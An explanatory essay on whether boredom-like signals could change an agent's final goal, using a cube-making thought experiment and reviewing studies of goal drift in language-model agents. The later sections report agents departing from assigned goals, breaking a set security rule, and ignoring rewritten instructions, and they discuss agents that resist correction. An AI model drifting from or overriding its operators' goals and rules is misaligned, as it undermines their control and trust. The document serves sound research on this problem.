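The new method makes 90 cubes an hour on average, so an hour's trial makes 10 fewer cubes than the old method would, on average. If the new method turns out to make 140, the machine keeps it and gains 40 cubes in every later hour. Otherwise the machine goes back to the old method and loses nothing more. On average, the trial therefore adds 20 cubes to each later hour.

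| What the machine does | Average cubes in the first hour | Average cubes in each later hour | Average total after 11 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old method | 100 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Tries the new method and keeps the better one | 90 | 120 | 1,290 |
| Makes spheres instead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trial is worthwhile if the machine will work for at least one more hour afterwards. A boredom-like signal could prompt the trial. Suppose the old method's score starts at 100 and drops by 1 point for each hour with no improvement. After 11 hours the score is 89, below the new method's 90, so the machine tries the new method. It then keeps whichever method makes more cubes.

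The machine has become bored with a method and dropped it to serve its final goal of making cubes. The boredom signal has changed the machine's task but not that goal. Making spheres would also be a change, but it would produce no cubes, so the machine has no reason to do it.

An agent can therefore pursue one goal forever without repeating one activity, so the premise that such a pursuit is repetition is mistaken. The proofreader can keep her daughter's welfare as a final goal for 20 years without doing the same thing all day.

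The case is harder when the machine has no better method left to find. Suppose it now makes 140 cubes an hour, and an untried method is equally likely to yield 40 or 150. On average, an hour's trial would lose 45 cubes and gain only 5 in each later hour, so the machine would need nine more hours of work to break even. When it is certain that nothing can beat its current method, a trial has no value.

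A boredom signal that tracked the value of information would stop once the agent had nothing useful left to learn, so it would be weakest when the work was most repetitive. The argument that boredom would make an agent abandon its final goal requires a signal that responds to repetition itself. But agents need a boredom-like signal because it helps them find something better, so evidence that capable agents need one doesn't show that they need the kind that would turn them against their goals.

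A machine also may not move on when it has finished. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It might make them and then keep checking that there are 32, long after a person would have found this unbearable, because each check makes it very slightly more certain and nothing else it could do would serve its goal better.

The cube-maker is a consistent counterexample, so it refutes the claim that a boredom-like signal must turn every capable agent against its final goal. It doesn't show that the machines people build will resemble it. The example depends on the assumptions that the machine has a fixed goal and that its signal affects only its choice of method, and a defender of the boredom argument could question either one.

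### A signal that is too crude

Suppose the designers attach the signal to cube-making in general instead of to each method. Every hour of cube-making then takes 1 point off the score of every cube method, while the score for making spheres stays at 20. After 81 hours, the old cube method scores 19 and the untried one scores 9, so the machine starts making spheres. The signal has pulled it away from cubes without making it try the method that might have produced more of them.

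Whether this is a change of final goal depends on the rest of the machine. One test is to offer to switch the signal off. If the machine still wants cubes and the signal only distracts it, it should accept, because without the signal it would go back to making at least 100 an hour. If it refuses because it now prefers spheres, the signal has changed what it wants, at least for the time being.

Bostrom's argument suggests that a cube-maker would repair such a signal beforehand if it could foresee the effect, but it might be unable to. A comment on the essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover* makes a similar point about thirst. People can work out why they get thirsty and question whether they want to, but they can't decide to stop getting thirsty. A machine might also understand that boredom was making it produce fewer cubes but be unable to turn it off.

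*Against Against Boredom*, a forum essay, shows how a crude signal could serve a goal. Its example is an agent that tries to keep as many future possibilities open as it can, feeling pleasure when their number rises and pain when it falls. The designer can add a constant amount of pain so that the agent also suffers when the number stays the same. This pushes the agent to leave a position that is better than everything nearby but worse than something further away. The essay compares this to simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse option to escape such positions.

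The pain of boredom doesn't change the agent's goal. But the agent's score would also stay the same if it had reached the best possible position, so boredom might drive it away from there too. Simulated annealing usually avoids this by accepting worse options less often as the search goes on. A boredom signal in an artificial agent could fade in the same way, but designers would have to choose how quickly.

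### Agents without a fixed goal

Bostrom's argument about preserving goals is clearest for a machine with a separate part that stores its goal. Armstrong notes that many designs, including neural networks, have no such part, and neither do people. Armstrong still expects that people could build agents without this part that have a very wide range of goals, but has to argue for this separately, because nobody could simply swap one goal for another in them.

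The forum essay *AI agents have contextual utility functions* argues, by counting the possibilities, that most agents don't want the same thing in every situation. An agent that rates each of three outcomes as good or bad can do so in eight ways. If it can rate them differently in each of four situations, there are 8⁴, or 4,096, combinations, and only eight of these keep the same ratings in all four. An agent that starts out with random preferences is therefore very unlikely to have constant ones.

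This is weak evidence about trained agents, because training doesn't pick preferences at random. Most random strings of letters are nonsense, but most books aren't, because authors don't choose letters at random. The essay also argues, more plausibly, that rewarding good performance in training does little to constrain what an agent wants in new situations.

Boredom could make an agent's preferences vary in this way if its situation included the time it had spent on an activity. A machine might want to make cubes at first and spheres after 81 hours of making cubes. Bostrom's argument would initially give it a reason to prevent the switch to spheres, because switching would mean fewer cubes, but after 81 hours the same argument would give it a reason to prevent a switch back. The machine might permanently keep whichever goal it had when it first became able to alter itself, or it might alternate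 for as long as it ran if it never planned that far ahead.

Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge and get their goals from users' prompts rather than from any lasting drive of their own. He also argues that an intelligence with a separate goal would face an impossible calculation, because nobody could work out all the effects of its possible actions. This last point seems too strong. A company can't work out all the effects of its actions either, but it can still pursue profit with rough estimates.

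If Heylighen is right about where language models get their values, the models may also have picked up people's impatience with pointless goals. A language model told to make cubes forever might then give up, as a person would. This would support the boredom argument's conclusion for those models, but they would be giving up because they resemble people, not because they are intelligent.

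## Can such a signal change goals that were learned in training?

The cube-maker kept its final goal partly because the example gave it a goal that its boredom signal couldn't change. People and most agents trained by reinforcement learning have no written-down final goal. Experience shapes their goals, so prolonged boredom might change them.

### Willpower and revaluation

Bieleke and Wolff (2021), in *It's not a bug, it's boredom*, argue that boredom makes people revalue rewards, and that this is one reason why sticking to a long-term aim takes willpower. They were commenting on a theory by George Ainslie, which says that the value of a delayed reward falls along a hyperbola:

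V = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

*A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay and *k* sets how impatient the person is. Suppose *k* is 1 per day. The proofreader can go out one evening, which is worth 4, or work that evening and finish a book on time four days later, which is worth 10. Six days before that evening, going out is worth 4/7, or about 0.57, and the finished book is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, so she plans to work. On the evening itself, going out is worth 4 and the book only 10/5, or 2, so she needs willpower to keep to her plan. With the constant discount factor used in reinforcement learning, her ranking would never flip.

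Ainslie distinguishes suppression, the effortful resisting of a temptation, from resolve, in which a person treats today's choice as a test of whether she will keep to her plans in general. Boredom makes suppression harder because, as Wolff and Martarelli argued, the current activity loses value and takes more effort to continue. Bieleke and Wolff regard the weakness of suppression as useful, because someone who could stick to any aim without effort would have little reason to explore.

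Most of the evidence comes from short tasks. In *Trajectories of boredom in self-control demanding tasks* (Bieleke, Barton and Wolff, 2021), 719 people transcribed text for two, four or eight minutes and then did a Stroop task. Boredom was closely associated with how much self-control people used and how taxing they found it. Bieleke and Wolff extend this finding to long-term aims by argument rather than experiment.

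Even if they are right, this kind of revaluation doesn't have to change a final goal. The proofreader who goes out may regret it the next morning and still want the book finished as much as before. To show that boredom changed her final goal, we would need evidence that her priorities stayed different after the boredom passed.

### Do bored people change careers or values?

*On the Function of Boredom* proposes that boredom encourages people to take up a different goal but doesn't favour any particular one. In one example, a driver on a long journey stares at a dead animal by the road, which is only a change of task. *Getting trapped in a dead end?* extends the idea to goals that people can no longer achieve, arguing that boredom should help them let go and find something else. It cautions, however, that most research on individual differences concerns boredom proneness rather than episodes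 of boredom.

Research on why people give up long-term goals points more to obstacles than to boredom. According to the review *You have to let go sometimes*, people who repeatedly run into obstacles often enter an "action crisis", in which they keep weighing whether to go on. Over time, the goal tends to seem less desirable as well as less attainable. This change can last, but it starts from failure. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* of goal adjustment found that action crises were associated with giving up goals, but did not find enough evidence that people's feelings beforehand contributed.

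Studies of work come closer to examining lasting boredom. *New article on work engagement and boredom at work*, on the psychologist Wilmar Schaufeli's website, describes a three-wave survey that linked boredom at work to distress and thoughts of leaving. But people who think about leaving may not leave, and those who do may still have the same goals. Other workers make their existing job more interesting. *New publication on boredom and work engagement*, on the same website, reports that among 1,630 highly educated Finnish employees, those who sought out challenges at work tended to be less bored three years later.

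Many bored workers don't seem to change anything. Workplace Insight (2023) reports research by Lotta Harju of emlyon business school, who surveyed employees of 40 Finnish municipalities twice, 18 months apart. Between the surveys, the employees' boredom and exhaustion stayed the same or got worse. But people who quit out of boredom may have been missing from the second survey, which would make boredom look more persistent than it is.

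These studies give some reason to think that boredom makes people consider leaving a job, but no direct evidence that it changes what they value for its own sake. It could still do so indirectly. For example, the proofreader might open a bakery because she is bored with reference lists, and after ten years care about good bread even when nobody pays her for it. Boredom would have contributed to that value by leading her to the work where she acquired it. To look for this effect, researchers could follow people for years, repeatedly measuring their boredom, their obstacles at work and their values. If boredom itself contributes to the change, it should predict later changes in values among people who faced similar obstacles.

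### A novelty bonus becomes part of the goal

Designers can make a machine's goals depend on novelty much more directly. Suppose they train a cube-making machine by reinforcement and, to stop it getting stuck, add a bonus for novelty:

Reward = cubes + 5 × novelty

| How the machine spends an hour | Cubes | Novelty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes cubes in the usual way | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Builds a strange sculpture | 0 | 3 | 15 |
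| Builds a similar sculpture later | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Training strengthens whichever behavior earned the most reward, so the machine learns to build the sculpture. As with a reward for learning progress, the distraction lasts until the novelty runs low, in this case below 2.

The designers meant novelty to help the machine make cubes, but the reward counts novelty whether or not it helps. A machine trained on this reward may come to seek novelty for its own sake, much as Yudkowsky thinks people do. It would then leave its cubes to pursue a goal it had learned in training, because the designers had rewarded novelty as well as cubes. An observer might mistake novelty for a new and better goal that the machine chose because it was bored.

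It also matters when developers add or remove the bonus. If they train the machine on cubes alone and add the bonus later, the further training may change its final goal, but this doesn't mean the machine has decided that cubes are dull. If they remove the bonus after training has ended, any taste for novelty the machine has acquired may remain, because no new reward corrects it.

A signal that doesn't change the reward can still change an agent's goals indirectly if the agent keeps learning. If the signal prompts the agent to try other activities, and some of them earn rewards the designers overlooked, the agent may learn new goals from them. An agent that has stopped learning can't change in this way, though its behaviour can still vary with its situation.

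### Are trained desires too weak to last?

Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent could pursue almost any aim if its standing desire for that aim were strong enough to override everything else. In the EA Forum post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) doubts that the machines we build would have such desires, because developers can't write values directly into an AI. They train it and get whatever system results. He adds that if developers did learn how to install values, they could give an AI good ones much more easily.

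His larger argument assumes there are objective moral facts. A machine far more intelligent than any person would work out that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, just as it would work out mathematical truths. If it were fully rational, it would then act on what it had learned. He thinks even a strong desire for paperclips wouldn't stop it, because people have overcome some of their evolved instincts by reflecting on them. He still puts the probability that the orthogonality thesis is true at close to 50%.

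The point about training is correct, but it doesn't show that trained desires are weak. Nobody wrote the desire to protect one's children into human beings either, and for many parents it overrides nearly everything else. How an agent acquired a desire doesn't determine how strong it is or how long it will last. The point does show that developers can't assume a trained machine has one clear and permanent goal. It might have several that conflict, and reflection might lead it to give one up.

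The point about training, like Goertzel's doubts about a machine obsessed with pi, concerns which machines people are likely to build, not which are possible. Another EA Forum essay, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, criticizes people for conflating the two kinds of claim.

The comparison with human instincts is less convincing. People usually resist an instinct for the sake of something else they care about, such as their health or other people. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have no other concern to weigh against them, unless knowing a moral fact can motivate an agent that has no relevant desire. Philosophers disagree about whether it can. One reader of the post also objected that reasoning makes beliefs more coherent, but many incompatible sets of beliefs can be equally coherent, so a machine could reason perfectly and still end up with bad values.

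The argument is about whether paperclips are worth making, not about boredom. A machine that saw they were worthless would have as much reason to stop on its first day as after a million paperclips. Boredom should depend on how long the machine had been making them, and it could turn the machine against a worthwhile goal as easily as a worthless one.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

Language-model agents sometimes depart from a goal over time, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions gave each agent a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In one experiment, the agents then received emails and news articles meant to push them towards a competing goal, such as making more money. All four drifted to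 some extent, but much less when told to pursue only the assigned goal.

Another experiment better distinguishes boredom from other causes. The agents had to pursue profit until the fund had grown large enough, then switch to their main goal of cutting emissions. If they got bored, they should have been more willing to switch after pursuing profit for longer. Instead, the longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted from their main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. The agents were also generally worse at selling stocks they no longer needed than at choosing what to buy.

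Arike and colleagues then tested why the agents drifted. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. Next they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text. The more random text there was, the more the agents failed to pursue their goal afterwards, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, even when it is nonsense. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

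Copying made these agents more likely to keep doing what they had been doing, which is nearly the opposite of how boredom affects people. The experiments could have missed some boredom, because the drift score compares each run with another in which nobody pressed the agent to change. If an agent lost interest equally in both runs, the score would not show it.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, avoided this problem by scoring the agent's investments directly:

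Drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total money

An agent with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept its drift at about 0 for 30 rounds, even under pressure to change. The newer models therefore showed no sign of losing interest, although 30 rounds with fresh news and prices may not be dull enough to test this properly.

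The newer models were still prone to copying another model's drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 rounds and then rewrote its instructions to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude usually did too when it reasoned first. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered better from another agent's drift, perhaps because the task was simpler.

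Copying doesn't explain all drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 12 requests and a rule to follow throughout. When the rule favoured speed over security, and comments in the code argued for security, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. It drifted far less when the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift away from the instruction and towards values they hold strongly, probably from training.

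One of their results looks a little more like boredom. Two models broke a rule about passwords more often as the work went on, although nobody had argued against the rule. A separate model that read their output found no sign that they had planned to break it, so these may have been lapses like those of a tired or bored proofreader. But the record of past work was also getting longer, which could make a rule harder to follow. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving agents equally long records of either repetitive or varied work. If boredom is the cause, agents should have more lapses after the repetitive work.

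None of these experiments shows a trained goal changing. The researchers gave the agents written goals and did not retrain the models while they worked. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study goals learned in training.

A boredom-like signal might even reduce some drift. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift occurs when a temporary subgoal takes over from the overall task, and a common example is an agent that keeps searching a topic after it has found what it needs. A signal that responded to the lack of new information would cue the agent to stop searching and finish the task.

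### How far the signal should reach

For a designer who wants this benefit, the safest choice is to let the signal change the agent's methods and the order of its tasks. It could also prompt the agent to propose a new instrumental goal, which the agent or its operator would then judge by whether it serves the final goal. The signal should not alter the final goal or make novelty part of it. The operator should still be able to change the final goal because, as Menon and colleagues point out, an agent that resists all drift may also resist correction.

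Goal drift is sometimes easy to tell from sensible adaptation. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to fix a login bug. Updating a related security library is part of the job, but speeding up unrelated database queries is drift. Other cases are harder. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no agreed criterion for goal drift, and that distinguishing it from sensible adaptation is still an open problem.

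Keeping a goal outside the part of the agent that the signal affects may protect it. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes a game-playing agent with a separate store for its commitments. By the study's measure, the agent never abandoned its plans with the store, while abandonment reached the maximum without it, though this rests on only two usable runs of one game. A plan also isn't a final goal, and a boredom-like signal should stop an agent from sticking to a bad plan. An agent whose goals exist only in its training may have nothing to put in such a store.

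Designers would therefore have to test whether the signal stays within its limits. The drift tests in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) present an agent with a changed objective as if it followed naturally from the original. The agent passes if it keeps the original objective and asks for confirmation before changing it. In these tests, the pressure to change comes from outside the agent. A test of a boredom-like signal should instead give the agent long, dull work and access to something more interesting, without anyone suggesting that it switch.

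The cube-making machine shows how such a test could work. Suppose it has been told that this is its last hour, and it can either make 10 cubes in the usual way or do something new that yields fewer. Nothing it learns can help it later, so a machine whose only goal is making cubes should not choose the new activity. A machine trained on the reward above should give up as many as 5 cubes for each unit of novelty.

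The designers could give this choice to a fresh copy of the machine, to a copy that has made cubes for a thousand hours with the signal on, and to a duplicate of that experienced copy with the signal switched off. If the fresh copy gives up cubes, its original training already made novelty part of its goal. If only the copy with the signal on gives them up, the signal is distracting the machine without having changed its goal. If the fresh copy does not give up cubes but the experienced copy does, even with the signal off, the experienced copy's goal has probably changed. With a language-model agent, the designers should also clear the record of its recent work before testing the copy with the signal off. Otherwise, an agent that had spent its last few hours building sculptures might build another just by imitating that work.
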